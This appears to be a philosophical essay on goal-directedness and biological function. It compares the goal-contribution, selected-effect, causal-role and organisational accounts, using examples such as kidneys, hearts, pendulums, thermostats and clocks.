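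The experiment gives no reason to doubt that there are facts to find. Each network had learned one task and not the other, and Rajcic and Søgaard could have found out which by giving it examples to classify. The experiment showed only that one method of reading the answer from the weights failed. The question about cheese is more serious, but experimenters can answer part of it by offering the mouse a different cheese, or by feeding it first. If two descriptions of the mouse's goal predict the same behaviour in every situation, there may be no further fact about which is right. And how well a model fits a system depends on both, so we can learn something about the mouse from a good fit.

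### Are some frames better than others?

Bedau raised three objections to the view that a persistent and plastic system has a goal only relative to human interest in it. The view implies that goal-directed systems could not exist without people. It also implies that undiscovered forms of life have no goals, because nobody takes an interest in them. Finally, someone can care whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl without giving the marble a goal.

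These are strong objections to making goals depend on interest, but a frame doesn't have to be an interest. People invented the kilogram, yet dinosaurs weighed thousands of kilograms before there were people. Likewise, if the standard is that an animal changes its behaviour when the results change, an animal can meet it before anyone discovers that animal. Bedau's third objection still shows that caring about an end state is a poor standard.

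Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat a system as an agent when this is the most useful way to understand it. Samengo suggests weighing the simplicity of a description against the errors it produces. If the demon works only on weekdays, "the gas wants to shrink" will be wrong on weekends, and a better description will include the demon's schedule.

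By this standard, saying that a pendulum's goal is to hang straight down has limited use. It predicts where the bob will stop in still air but not in a steady wind, while the equation of motion is short and covers both cases. No equation that short describes a cat hunting a mouse. Saying that the cat's goal is to catch the mouse predicts that the cat will go round a chair or wait behind a door, even in a room where nobody has watched it before.

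However, usefulness depends partly on who is predicting. A being that could calculate every nerve impulse in the cat would not need to mention its goal. It would be odd if the cat had a goal for us and none for that being, since we would both agree that the cat would go round the other side if someone moved the chair. That fact does not depend on anyone's needs, and neither does the fact that a thermostat will stop controlling a room if someone cuts the sensor's wire.

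The choice of frame for a system can also depend on the question being asked. To forecast the temperature of the room with the proportional cooler and the room that opens onto a cellar, one can say that both seek 20 degrees or that neither does. But anyone who wants to change the temperature has to distinguish the two rooms, because only the cooler has a dial.

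## Does a part have a function only if it serves a goal?

The dispute about which systems have goals also matters for functions, because some philosophers, including Nagel, hold that a part has a function only if it contributes to a goal of some system. On Nagel's version of this goal-contribution account, saying that an item in a system has a certain function in a given environment presupposes that the system is directed to some goal, and that the function helps the system reach or maintain that goal. Suppes (1980), reviewing Nagel's *Teleology Revisited*, gives chlorophyll as an example. When a green plant has water, carbon dioxide and sunlight, the function of its chlorophyll is to enable it to perform photosynthesis.

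Let i be a kidney and S a mammal's body, which keeps its blood at about 90 per cent water. After the mammal has had a long drink, the kidney removes the extra water, which helps the body reach its goal, so removing water is one of the kidney's functions. The kidney also fills the bladder and adds to the animal's weight, but neither keeps the water content steady. The environment matters because in a desert with nothing to drink, the kidney serves the same goal by holding water back.

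This analysis would be circular if we had to know what a system's parts are for before we could identify its goals. Tugby thinks we don't have to, because an experimenter can disturb a system and see what state it returns to while knowing little about how it works. For example, physiologists could have discovered that blood stays at 90 per cent water before they knew which organs kept it there.

It follows that the criteria for having goals also determine which parts have functions. If mammals had no goals, their kidneys would still remove water, but this would be only an effect, not a function. The part itself does not need a goal, so a coat peg can have a function by serving the goals of the people who use it. A kidney can have a function because it helps a mammal survive, even if the mammal's survival serves no further purpose.

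### Performing a function and having one

Christopher Boorse, a philosopher of medicine, developed the account in the most detail. In 1976 he defined what it is to perform a function on a single occasion. In a slightly simplified form, X performs the function Z at time t if

X does Z at t, and this helps to bring about a goal G of a goal-directed system S.

If a book in a soldier's pocket stops a bullet, it performs the function of stopping it, because the soldier has the goal of staying alive. But the book does not *have* this function, because it does not stop bullets regularly. Boorse did not specify how often something must perform a function to have it. He imagined a man born with a bursa of Fabricius, an immune organ found in birds. If the organ protected the man from viruses all his life, Boorse thought it would be natural to call this its function in him, even though it arose from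 a chance mutation and nobody else had one.

Medicine needs a standard for kinds of organ as well as for individual ones. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, defines a normal function as a statistically typical contribution to the survival and reproduction of the individuals in a reference class, which is an age group of one sex of a species. If a squirrel escaped being run over because its tail had caught in a crack, protection from cars would still not be a function of squirrels' tails. Human lenses have the function of focusing light on the retina, even though some people have cataracts. Boorse divides species by age because, for example, a child's skeleton has to grow and an adult's does not. He defines a disease as an internal state that reduces some function below its typical efficiency.

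### Which goals count?

Boorse describes an organism as having goals at many levels. Its cells make compounds that allow its muscles to contract, which allows it to spin a web or build a nest, which helps it survive and reproduce. On his view, a part's function is what it contributes to the top-level goals, survival and reproduction. He therefore says that the kidney's function is to eliminate wastes, not to keep the bladder full.

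The same behaviour may serve several top-level goals. A bird that eats insects helps to preserve itself, its species and its genes, and may also help to keep the number of insects in balance. A geneticist and an ecologist can therefore assign different functions to this behaviour.

Boorse attributes this to a feature of Sommerhoff's analysis. If an organism is directed to one state, and that state causes another throughout the same range of circumstances, the organism is also directed to the second state. This seems to produce too many goals. A living mammal breathes out carbon dioxide wherever it can survive, so if it is directed to staying alive, it is also directed to adding carbon dioxide to the air. Its heart would then have the function of helping it do so.

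According to Boorse, biologists' interests determine which of an organism's top goals are relevant, and physiologists are interested in individual survival and reproduction. He adds that once biologists have chosen a goal, what contributes to it is an empirical question. That is true, but because biologists choose the goal, facts about the mammal alone do not make pumping blood a function of its heart and adding carbon dioxide to the air a mere effect.

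Tugby wants a system's own nature to determine its goals. He therefore needs a way to rule out adding carbon dioxide to the air as a mammal's goal without relying on what biologists care about. He could look at what the mammal compensates for. It would breathe harder if the air ran short of oxygen, but not to replace carbon dioxide that an experimenter had removed from the air around it. On this test, keeping up its oxygen supply is a goal and adding carbon dioxide to the air is not, whoever is studying the mammal.

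### Tugby's four tests

Tugby defends the goal-contribution account by setting four tests for any theory of functions. The theory should identify what in the world makes claims about functions true. It should roughly fit how scientists and other people use the word "function". It should make sense of the explanations in which functions appear. It should also distinguish normal functions from accidents, and a part that malfunctions from one that never had the function.

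His answer to the first test is that the system really has a goal and the part really contributes to it. How good this answer is depends on whether there are facts about goals.

For the second test, Tugby considers effects that nobody would call functions. Some genes can cause cancer, but that is not their function. He says this is because cancer damages the body, whose goal is health and fitness. But a tumour is also a system, and it can grow, draw in blood vessels and come back after treatment. If it has goals of its own, a gene that drives its growth has a function in the tumour. Supporters of the account could accept this, since a tapeworm's hooks have a function for the tapeworm but none for its host, and the gene might be similar.

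Tugby's other example is rocks in a river, which can widen its delta, although no geologist would call this their function. He replies that rocks are parts of the rock cycle but arguably not of river water systems. This distinction seems odd, since the bed and banks determine where a river flows. A better reply would be that widening the delta serves no goal, but Tugby thinks the water cycle may have goals. A wider delta exposes more water to the sun, so more evaporates and continues round the cycle. If the cycle's goal is to keep water moving, widening the delta may be a function of the rocks.

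Tugby's third test involves two kinds of question. One is about a part's present contribution, such as what the kidneys do for the body, which the account describes directly. The other is about history, such as why mammals have kidneys. Tugby can answer that kidneys helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, and that those animals passed them on. On his view, this history explains why the kidneys are there but is not part of what it means for them to have a function. A new trait can therefore have a function as soon as it appears. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, give the example of a mutation that allows a bacterium to digest a new type of sugar. The mutation helps the bacterium survive before natural selection has had time to favour it.

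The fourth test is harder for an account based on what parts contribute. Neither a badly diseased heart nor a wooden spoon contributes anything by pumping, but only the heart is defective. Boorse argues that this is because the heart belongs to an anatomical type whose members typically pump blood, while spoons belong to no such type. This explanation works because we can recognise a heart by its structure and its place in the body, even if it has never pumped.

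### Noses, hearts and livers

The appeal to what is typical faces several objections. Noses hold up glasses, which help people to see and so to survive. If nearly everyone wore glasses, holding them up would be a typical contribution to survival, and therefore a normal function of the nose. The philosopher Karen Neander thought this result was wrong. Boorse accepts it, and compares noses with the flippers of sea turtles. Turtles use their flippers to dig holes for their eggs, and digging seems to be a function of the flippers whether or not they evolved for it.

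A turtle has to move its flippers to dig, whereas a nose just stays where it is and opticians make glasses to fit it. But a skull also protects the brain by staying where it is, so Boorse is right not to exclude the nose. Heart sounds are more awkward for him, because he says the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make sounds. Doctors listen to those sounds to diagnose illness, and if this regularly helped most people survive, Boorse would have to say that hearts had acquired a second function.

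Another objection imagines a pandemic that leaves only one heart in ten pumping, while machines keep everyone else alive. Among people living at the time, a heart that does not pump would be typical, so it would seem to be normal. Boorse replies that the reference class should extend into the past. He points out that if the whole earth went dark for two days, we would not conclude that seeing had stopped being a function of the eye.

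Tugby reports that Boorse seems to think the class should extend back somewhere between two lifetimes and a thousand years. Suppose it covers four generations of equal size, and nearly all hearts pumped before the pandemic. After one generation of the pandemic, 77.5 per cent of the hearts in the class pumped, so a stopped heart is still defective. The figure falls to 55 per cent after two generations and 32.5 per cent after three. By then a stopped heart is typical, although it is no different from the stopped hearts that counted as defective two generations earlier.

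Over a long enough period, this might be acceptable. If people had relied on artificial pumps for ten thousand years, we might think of the heart as a useless remnant, like the pelvis of a whale. But on Boorse's account, when the heart loses its function depends on how long a period we choose to count. Tugby replies only that we may not be able to define every concept precisely. Boorse concedes a similar vagueness about how common a contribution must be in a species to count as normal, but he points out that other theories are vague too. Anyone who explains functions by past selection, for example, has to say how often a trait must have helped its bearers.

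It is also unclear which living individuals to include. In *What is it to be healthy?*, Kingma (2007) argues that Boorse cannot defend his claim that empirical facts alone determine what is healthy. The choice of reference class is one reason to doubt the claim. Boorse compares an old man's heart with those of other old men, so it can be normal even if it pumps less than a young man's. If he compared a heavy drinker's liver only with the livers of other heavy drinkers, a scarred liver could be normal too. Boorse says members of a class must share a functional design, and he could add that heavy drinkers have the same design as everyone else. But then he has to explain why an old heart has a different design while a scarred liver has the usual design and is working badly, and he cannot settle that by counting hearts and livers.

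What is normal also depends on the situation. Digestion slows during hard exercise because more blood goes to the muscles. Dong and Piccinini say that this is not a malfunction, since a part has to perform its function at a rate appropriate to the circumstances. We cannot use statistics to determine which rates are appropriate, because livers typically fail after a large dose of poison, just as digestion typically slows in runners. The organism's goals distinguish these cases better, since slower digestion helps the runner but liver failure does not help the poisoned person.

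### How much adaptiveness do functions need?

Boorse says that organisms are goal-directed because they tend to adjust their behaviour when their surroundings change, in ways that keep some result constant. This is adaptiveness in the compensating sense. *Health and Functional Efficiency* defends the same view of functions and assigns functions to the parts of a "directively organized" system.

Boorse denies that the constant result has to be an equilibrium. An animal upsets its equilibrium when it perceives, moves, grows or reproduces. He thinks it is at least as true that an animal keeps its internal state steady in order to do these things as the reverse.

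If all compensating systems have goals, a thermostat's parts can have functions because they serve the thermostat's own goal. Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms, and Tugby says the strip's function is to gauge temperature. If only systems that regulate their own survival have goals, the strip has a function only because it serves the people who use the thermostat, but the kidney keeps its function.

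Requiring systems with goals to be able to learn would have a much stranger result. If plants cannot learn, then chlorophyll, roots and leaves would have no function in the plant. A botanist might still give chlorophyll a function serving the goals of an animal that eats the plant, but that is not what we mean when we say that chlorophyll enables the plant to photosynthesize. Anyone who accepts the goal-contribution account therefore has a good reason not to require learning.

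At the other extreme, suppose that goals require no adaptiveness and that a pendulum has the goal of hanging straight down. The earth helps bring the bob to that position by pulling on it, so the earth performs a function by Boorse's definition. Friction at the pivot also performs one, because it helps the pendulum stop swinging. Dirt in the pivot might have a function too, because it would make the pendulum settle sooner.

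One could accept all this, since the same thing can help one system and hinder another. But saying that friction has the function of stopping the pendulum would add very little to saying that friction stops it. In particular, it gives us no sensible standard for malfunction. A kidney that removes much less water than other kidneys may be defective. By the same comparison, a pivot with much less friction than usual would be defective too, though it would only let the pendulum swing for longer.

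Supporters of the account disagree about whether to allow such cases. According to Tugby, the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite required only that a system be able to reach its goal in more than one set of conditions, which a marble in a bowl can do. Nagel tried to exclude marbles and pendulums by requiring independent variables, although he suggested there might be no clear cut-off between systems with goals and systems without them.

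Tugby takes what he calls a "liberal stance" and accepts goals in systems with fairly little plasticity and persistence. He denies that a marble rolling across a floor has a goal, because it does not return to its course after someone pushes it aside. This reason does not rule out a goal for a marble in a bowl, which does return to the bottom. He suggests that the water and rock cycles might well be goal-directed, and that if they are, it is appropriate to assign functions to their parts.

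The water cycle is the easier of the two to defend. When more water evaporates, more eventually falls as rain, so the amount in the air does not keep rising. Rain might therefore have the function of limiting how much water the air holds. But then it is hard to see why a crack near the bottom of a rock pool would not also have a function, since a pool fed by a stream can settle at a steady depth as water drains through the crack.

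The rock cycle is more puzzling. Rock melts, cools, wears down into sediment, hardens and may eventually melt again. It is not obvious what state this process restores after a disturbance, so it is hard to say what any particular rock contributes to.

Tugby uses goals to explain why some effects, such as widening a delta, are not functions. His liberal stance makes the account less useful for this, because the easier it is for a system to have a goal, the fewer effects he can exclude. His restriction of goals to plastic and persistent systems still excludes an electron, but apparently not the rock pool.

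In their revision of the account, Dong and Piccinini write that being goal-directed seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's traits to have functions. They instead list four biological goals: survival, development, reproduction and helping others. On their version, a type of trait has a biological function if it regularly contributes to at least one of these goals. Friction at a pendulum's pivot would therefore have no biological function, however reliably it brings the bob to rest.

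Dong and Piccinini describe the four goals as ones that populations of organisms must pursue to continue existing. This description fits survival and reproduction better than helping others, since some animals live alone and abandon their eggs. It also doesn't explain what it takes to *pursue* a goal. A plant may grow towards the light without wanting to, and they still have to explain why it is pursuing a goal when a pendulum returning to rest is not.

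## Can functions be explained without goals?

On the goal-contribution account, we can't know what a heart is for until we know which goals an animal has. Three rival accounts define function without goals. The first explains the heart's function by the history of hearts, the second by what the heart contributes to circulation, and the third by how an animal and its heart keep each other in existence.

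### Wright's formula

In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that "the function of X is Z" means:

X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and their blood circulates because they have hearts, so pumping blood is a function of the heart. Hearts also make a throbbing sound, but that is not why animals have them, so making the sound is not a function. The formula also covers things people put in place. In an example from *Function and Teleology*, wipers are on a windscreen because they remove water from it.

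Wright kept functions apart from goals because he thought that only behaviour can be directed to a goal. Babcock (2023) reports in *Teleology and function in non-living nature* that Wright's example was a chair, which has a function but no goals because it cannot act. Wright thought that even when a thing does behave, its goal and its function could differ, as in his example of plankton. Moving a lamp can show that their goal is constant light, but we have to find out why they behave this way at all to discover the function.

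The formula counts too many effects as functions. *Functional explanation* describes a pebble that props up a rock in a stream. Without the rock, the current would wash the pebble away, so the pebble is there because it props up the rock. It also props up the rock because it is there. The pebble therefore meets both of the formula's conditions, but it would be odd to say that its function is to prop up the rock.

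### Past selection

Godfrey-Smith (1993) writes in *Functions* that much of the later literature refines Wright's idea. The main refinement is the selected-effect account, on which a trait has the function of producing an effect if natural selection favoured the trait in the past for producing that effect. This excludes the pebble, because pebbles do not reproduce and so could not have been selected for propping up rocks.

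Suppose one animal in a hundred inherits a heart that pumps slightly better, and these animals leave 10 per cent more offspring than the others. After a hundred generations, more than 99 in a hundred will have the better heart. Its throbbing noise will have spread too, but only as a side effect, because a silent heart that pumped equally well would have spread just as fast.

This account works best for malfunction. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping because it descends from hearts that selection favoured for pumping. That remains true however many hearts stop, so the account avoids the problem that the pandemic posed for Boorse's statistics. It also gives chlorophyll a function without requiring us to decide whether plants pursue goals.

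One objection is that Harvey knew nothing of natural selection, so he can't have meant that selection favoured hearts because they pump. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, who defends the account, says she is not analysing what people mean by such words. People talked about water for thousands of years before chemists found out what it was, and the same could be true of functions.

This reply doesn't help with traits that have no history of selection. On this account, a bacterium's new ability to digest a sugar has no function at first, even if the bacterium already depends on that ability. A more extreme case is an exact copy of a living deer that forms by chance from loose molecules. Its heart pumps blood round its body, but the copy has no ancestors, so on this account the heart has no function and would not be malfunctioning if it stopped.

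A supporter could accept this, since no such deer will ever exist. But the deer illustrates the more general complaint that the selected-effect account makes a trait's function independent of what the trait does now. Tugby mentions fish that live in darkness. If selection in their distant ancestors were enough, their eyes would still have the function of seeing. Restricting the account to recent selection removes the function of these eyes, but the chance deer has no recent selection either.

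### Cummins on why the heart is there

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejected Wright's starting point, that a thing's function explains why it is there. He thought this works only when somebody put the thing there on purpose. A sundial's pointer is there because its maker expected it to cast a shadow on the dial. Suppose that a piece of a ruined building fell onto a mosaic and stuck there, and local people have used its shadow to tell the time for centuries. Telling the time may now be its function, but that does not explain how it got there.

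Nobody put hearts into animals, and Cummins denied that natural selection can take a maker's place in explaining why they are there. His example is the contractile vacuole, a small organ that single-celled organisms in fresh water use to expel excess water. Some marine species have one too, although seawater does not give them excess water. He argued that an organism has a vacuole because its genes specify one, whatever the vacuole does, and that selection can eliminate organisms with a bad genetic plan but cannot change the plan.

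*Functional Analysis and Etiology* (1993) replies that Cummins misrepresents how evolutionary explanations use functions. He does seem to leave out how selection affects which plans can arise. Suppose a mutation that improves a simple heart occurs once in a million births. A population with a thousand births per generation will wait about a thousand generations for it. If the simple heart is useful enough to raise that population to a million births per generation, the wait falls to about one generation. So complex hearts exist partly because of what simple hearts did, even though no heart grows because of what it is going to do.

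### Functions as contributions to a capacity

Cummins thought that functions explain what the containing system can do. His model is an assembly line. We explain how the line can produce a car, say, by dividing the work into simpler tasks and showing how they fit together, and the function of each worker or machine is to do its task. His definition, slightly simplified, is:

A part of a system has the function of doing F, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do G, if the part can do F in that system and the analysis adequately explains the system's capacity to do G partly by the part's capacity to do F.

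For the heart, s is the circulatory system, G is carrying food, oxygen and wastes around the body, and F is pumping. The definition does not require the circulatory system or the animal to have a goal.

The capacity does not have to be useful either. Cummins imagines that flying stops helping pigeons, perhaps because they have plenty of food, no serious predators and no need to migrate. He says their wings would still have the function of enabling flight, because we would still explain flight by what the wings do. On Boorse's version of the goal-contribution account, the wings would eventually lose this function if flying no longer helped pigeons survive or reproduce.

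Cummins also argued that accounts based on a favoured condition of the system, such as survival, face a dilemma. If survival matters because it is itself a function of the organism, then that function needs explaining too, which starts a regress. If survival isn't a function, the account may correctly list the effects that biologists call functions, but it doesn't explain why they call them that. Boorse can stop the regress by saying that survival is a goal and not a function, but he then has to explain what goals are.

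Critics usually object that Cummins's account allows too many functions. A body can make throbbing noises at various speeds, and we can explain this capacity partly by the heart's ability to beat at various rates, which seems to make noise-making a function of the heart. Cummins answers that an analysis explains more when the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, and when the parts have a complex organisation. Explaining a noise by smaller noises does poorly on all three counts. He admits that this makes the difference a matter of degree.

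Cummins's answer works well for pendulums. The laws of mechanics explain directly why a pendulum comes to rest, so there is little point in separating the contributions of gravity and friction and calling each a function. His answer works less well for a tumour. Some of its cells may dissolve the surrounding tissue while others attract blood vessels, and together they enable the tumour to spread. Cummins thinks this kind of organised capacity is worth analysing, so he has to say that these cells have functions relative to the tumour's capacity to spread.

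That may be acceptable, because a cancer researcher could well talk this way. Tugby objects that functions then depend on what interests us. But our interests only settle which capacity we ask about. Once we have named the capacity, it is a fact about the tumour which cells contribute to it, and it would still be a fact if nobody studied tumours.

Malfunction is a more serious problem. By Cummins's definition, a heart has the function of pumping only if it can pump. A heart too damaged to pump therefore has no such function, and we can't call it defective for failing to pump. Cummins could say that it belongs to a type of organ that normally pumps, but his definition doesn't supply the standard of normality he would need.

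### Parts that the system itself maintains

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, try to explain both why the heart is there and what it does now. On their organisational account, a part has a function if it meets three conditions:

1. The part helps to maintain the system's organisation.
2. The system's organisation helps to produce and maintain the part.
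3. The system is differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures that help to maintain it in different ways.

The first two conditions form a loop, which Mossio and colleagues call closure. The heart pumps blood, which brings food and oxygen to the animal's cells and removes their wastes. The living animal in turn grows the heart and maintains it. So the heart is there partly because it pumps, as Wright said, but the loop runs within the life of one animal rather than through its ancestors.

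The second condition separates functions from things that are merely useful. Oxygen helps maintain an animal, but the animal does not produce it, so oxygen has no function in this sense. The body does produce a tumour, but the tumour fails the first condition because it does not help maintain the body. This account also handles the chance deer better than the selected-effect account does. The deer's body did not make its heart, but as soon as the body starts maintaining the heart, pumping can be the heart's function.

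Mossio and colleagues accept that a heart might also have the function of making sounds, if doctors use the sounds to keep people alive. They call this a secondary function because it belongs to a more complex way of staying alive that includes medicine. Pumping is the primary function because the heart needs it even in the simplest organisation that can maintain one.

Reproduction causes more difficulty. Cummins pointed out that in certain salmon the working of the sex organs leads to the fish's death, so these organs can hardly have the function of maintaining the fish. Mossio and colleagues agree that reproductive organs have no function in the individual, but suggest that they have one in a larger system, such as a line of parents and offspring, that reproduces its members and that those members maintain. They admitted in 2009 that nobody had yet worked out a theory of such systems. Saborido,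 Mossio and Moreno took up the problem in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011).

If the system can extend over many generations, the account becomes more like the selected-effect account it was meant to improve on. A salmon has sex organs because its parents' sex organs worked, which is a fact about history. The two accounts still differ, because a line of salmon could continue this way even if selection had never had a rival line to act against.

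### Does self-maintenance bring goals back?

None of the three conditions mentions a goal, but Tugby suggests that one can easily restate the account in terms of goals. The system's goal would be to maintain itself, and a part would have a function when it contributes to this. Mossio and colleagues give him good grounds, since they write that closure itself determines a system's goals, which are "the stability points (or set of points) through which the system can exist".

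On this view, functions require closure, so every system whose parts have functions also has goals. A system can, however, have goals without its parts having functions. Mossio and colleagues say that a candle flame has closure because it helps to keep itself burning, so by their criterion it has goal states. But the flame is a single pattern that contributes to its own maintenance in a single way, so it isn't differentiated and its parts have no functions.

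The account's idea of a goal is so undemanding that it may not really make functions depend on goals. The imaginary cell described earlier repairs its membrane but does nothing about its falling supply of fuel. Its membrane and its chemistry maintain each other, and it has other parts that do other jobs, so the membrane meets all three conditions and has a function. But on Di Paolo's view, the cell lacks the adaptivity that purposes require. Someone who accepts both his view of goals and the organisational account of functions should therefore conclude that a part can have a function in a system that has no goals.

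### Functions in non-living nature

The requirement of differentiation is meant to avoid attributing functions to flames and hurricanes. The philosopher Justin Garson doubts that the account can separate living from nonliving things this way. His objection, which *Closure of constraints as a theoretical model* calls the "liberality objection", is that many simple systems that seem not to be alive also have closure. A river may be an example. Its channel guides the water, the water carves the channel, and bends and sandbars affect the flow in different ways. Mossio and colleagues could reply that the sun and gravity keep the river going and that the shape of its bed makes little difference to this.

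Babcock thinks philosophers should stop looking for an account of function that excludes non-living nature. He argues that Garson's account, a generalised version of the selected-effect account, also fails to exclude it. His main example is the evolution of minerals. He applies a revised version of Garson's account to it and concludes that minerals can have functions and that having a function comes in degrees.

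Sand is a simpler example of how selection might operate without life. Waves wear down soft grains faster than hard ones, so after a long time most of the grains on a beach are hard. Their hardness helps to explain why they are still there, much as pumping helps to explain why animals with hearts have survived. If outlasting other grains counts as selection, the grains' hardness may have the function of resisting wear. Supporters of the selected-effect account can avoid this conclusion by requiring that selected things copy themselves, since grains of sand do not.

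Babcock stipulates that functions imply teleology, so he does not present minerals as a case of functions without goals. He suggests that even a chair may have its function only because people have the goal of sitting. He also accepts the field theory of goals, which lets him find goals as well as functions in non-living nature. Someone who rejects field theory but accepts that selection gives minerals functions would have to say that these functions serve no goal.

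Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, takes nearly the opposite view. He holds that a function statement explains why something takes part in a goal-directed activity and so contributes to an agent's goal. He defines an agent as a system that pursues a way of life, as organisms do. On this view, a mineral could have a function for an animal that used it, but not in a world without agents. The account fits tools and organs well, but it would not persuade Cummins, who can explain what a pigeon's wings do for flight without asking what the pigeon is trying to achieve.

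### What functions and goals have in common

Functions and goals could be alike without either depending on the other. Enç and Adams (1992), in *Functions and Goal Directedness*, compare them by asking what having a function or a goal explains, given that a thing's present dispositions may not determine whether it has one. An ordinary deer's heart and the chance deer's heart have the same dispositions and push blood equally hard. If only the ordinary deer's heart has a function, having that function can't add to the force with which it pushes blood.

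Enç and Adams answer that functions and goals matter because they change how we classify what we are explaining, not because they work through a special causal mechanism. We can apply this to the two hearts. If both stopped, a blocked artery could explain why in each case, but on the selected-effect account only the ordinary deer's heart would have a malfunction to explain. Similarly, we can describe a torpedo's movement as a turn of ten degrees or as a turn towards a ship. The second description groups it with other turns, left and right, that have little in common except being towards the ship.

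### Three claims about independence

Three claims about whether functions are independent of goals are easy to confuse. The weakest is that one can *define* functions without mentioning goals. The selected-effect, causal-role and organisational accounts all do this, although the organisational account then derives goals from the closure it uses to define functions.

A stronger claim is that functions can exist where nothing has a goal. Cummins's account supports this most directly, because it requires only a system with a suitably organised capacity. The selected-effect account also supports it, because natural selection could favour leaves that catch more light in a world that contained only plants, even if plants have no goals. The organisational account supports it only if having a goal requires more than closure. The goal-contribution account, Babcock's stipulation and Nahas's view all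 rule it out.

The third claim is that something can have a goal although none of its parts has a function. The organisational account implies this for the candle flame, if we accept that account's undemanding idea of a goal. The chance deer is a more convincing case if we accept the selected-effect account. When hungry, the deer will look for food and walk round a fallen tree to reach it, as an ordinary deer would. It seems to have the goal of eating, yet neither its legs nor its stomach has a function on the selected-effect account. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to prefer Cummins's account, the organisational account or the goal-contribution account, all of which can give the deer's stomach a function once it digests food.

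## How can a clock have a function if it pursues no goal?

A clock and its parts clearly have functions, but the clock seems to have no goal, which is the reverse of the chance deer's case.

In a clock with a pendulum about a metre long, the pendulum takes one second to swing each way. A falling weight drives a train of wheels, which would keep speeding up if nothing held them back. The escapement, a rocking piece linked to the pendulum, catches the teeth of the last wheel and lets one tooth past for each full swing there and back. If that wheel has 30 teeth, it turns once a minute, and gears pass its motion to the hands. Each tooth also gives the pendulum a small push as it slips past, which keeps the pendulum swinging. Nothing in the clock compares the hands with the right time, so if someone sets it five minutes slow, it stays five minutes slow.

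This leads to an argument with an absurd conclusion:

1. A thing has a function only if it contributes to a goal.
2. Only an adaptive system has a goal.
3. A clock is not adaptive.
4. So neither the clock nor its escapement has a function.

The conclusion follows only if the goal in the first premise has to be the clock's own. The goal-contribution account does not require that, since a coat peg can serve its users' goals. One can therefore qualify the first premise by saying that the goal belongs to the clock's user or maker. One can also reject the premise and explain the function by the history of clocks or by what the escapement contributes to the clock's running. Saying that the clock does have a goal would not help much, because on Heylighen's account that goal would be keeping a steady swing, not showing the right time.

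### One product, many mechanisms

A sundial, a water clock and a pendulum clock work differently, but all show the time. The systems theorists C. West Churchman and Russell Ackoff, who published "Purposive Behavior and Cybernetics" in 1950, came to explain function by this kind of shared result, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Edgar Singer.

Churchman (1962), in *On Inquiring Systems*, gives the example of an electric stove. Several positions of a knob, say medium and high, will bring a pot of water to the boil. The positions differ in form but have a common product, so Churchman says they make up a functional class. This class involves no goal until we add a cook who can turn the knob to any of these positions. Churchman calls the cook a purposive individual and the boiling water the cook's purpose. The positions the cook can produce are then a "teleological class", and one can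 rank them by how effectively they achieve what the cook wants.

By this definition sundials, water clocks and pendulum clocks form a functional class, although none of them adjusts to anything. But such classes are easy to find. Rain, a burst pipe and a spilled bucket form one because they all make a pavement wet, yet nobody would say that rain is *for* wetting the pavement. Churchman needs someone like the cook, as well as a common product, to explain what a thing is for. He says the same about systems, which in his sense require possible alternatives and "a designer whose intentions are expressed" in what those alternatives could produce. He accepts that the solar system, as modern science describes it, is therefore not a system.

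In *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, Ackoff (1971) says that a single system has the function of producing an outcome if it can produce that outcome in different ways. He includes a heating system with a thermostat, and also a compass, because it points to the magnetic north pole in many different environments. He calls both "state-maintaining" and says that such systems are necessarily adaptive. They are not goal-seeking, however, because each event completely determines how they react. Goal-seeking requires a choice of behaviour. His example is an electronic rat in a maze that turns right when it hits a wall, then tries the opposite direction if it hits another.

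In Ackoff's classification, a compass has a function and is adaptive but seeks no goal. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that a system's function is to produce the outcomes that define its goals. Berrisford (2017), in *Ackoff's ideas*, complains that Ackoff uses "function" sometimes for an activity and sometimes for an aim, which may explain the difficulty.

People hang ordinary and radio-controlled clocks on the wall for the same reason, so both have the function of telling the time. Ackoff's 1971 paper does not discuss clocks, but its definition of function would wrongly exclude the ordinary clock, because it requires the ability to produce the same outcome in different ways. A radio-controlled clock has this ability, since it moves its hands back if it has gained time and forward if it has lost some. An ordinary clock drives its hands in the same way whatever happens. If it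 gains half a second a day, it will be about three minutes fast after a year, but its function will still be to tell the time.

*On Purposeful Systems* (1972), which Ackoff wrote with the psychologist Fred Emery, derives "function" from the concepts of traditional mechanism. Choice, goal-seeking and purposefulness come later, in that order, so function does not presuppose a goal in this scheme. *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) quotes Ackoff and Emery's charge that the lack of debate about teleology was "scholarly collusion in agreeing not to raise embarrassing questions".

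### The clock and its user

Pourdehnad and Ackoff (2001), in *On misdirected systems*, hold that every system has its functions in the larger systems that contain it. A car, for example, is part of a transport system, where its function is to carry people from place to place. Unlike Ackoff's 1971 definition, this account does not require the car to be able to do its job in more than one way, so it suits the clock much better.

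The larger system can be adaptive even if the clock is not. Suppose a woman has a train to catch every morning. Ackoff's 1971 paper measures how efficiently a system produces an outcome by adding up its possible courses of action:

efficiency = P₁E₁ + P₂E₂ + …

Each P is the probability that the system takes a particular course, and each E is the probability that this course produces the outcome. The woman looks at her kitchen clock on 70 per cent of mornings and asks a neighbour the time on the rest. She catches the train nine times in ten when she relies on the clock and six times in ten when she relies on the neighbour, so her efficiency is 0.63 + 0.18 = 0.81. Then the clock starts to lose time, and she catches the train on only half the mornings when she relies on it. Her efficiency falls to 0.53. She can restore it to 0.81 by resetting the clock each evening, or raise it to 0.6 by asking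 the neighbour every day. Either way she recovers at least some of the lost efficiency, which is what Ackoff means by adapting. The clock does not correct itself. It has a function because it helps her to catch the train, and the second premise of the argument can be true of her.

If everything gets its function from something larger, what does the largest thing get its function from? Pourdehnad and Ackoff raise this question about Newton's mechanical universe, and say that Newton saw the universe as a machine God had created to do his work. The woman's clock doesn't need such an answer, because it can have a function as long as she has a goal, whether or not she has a function in anything else.

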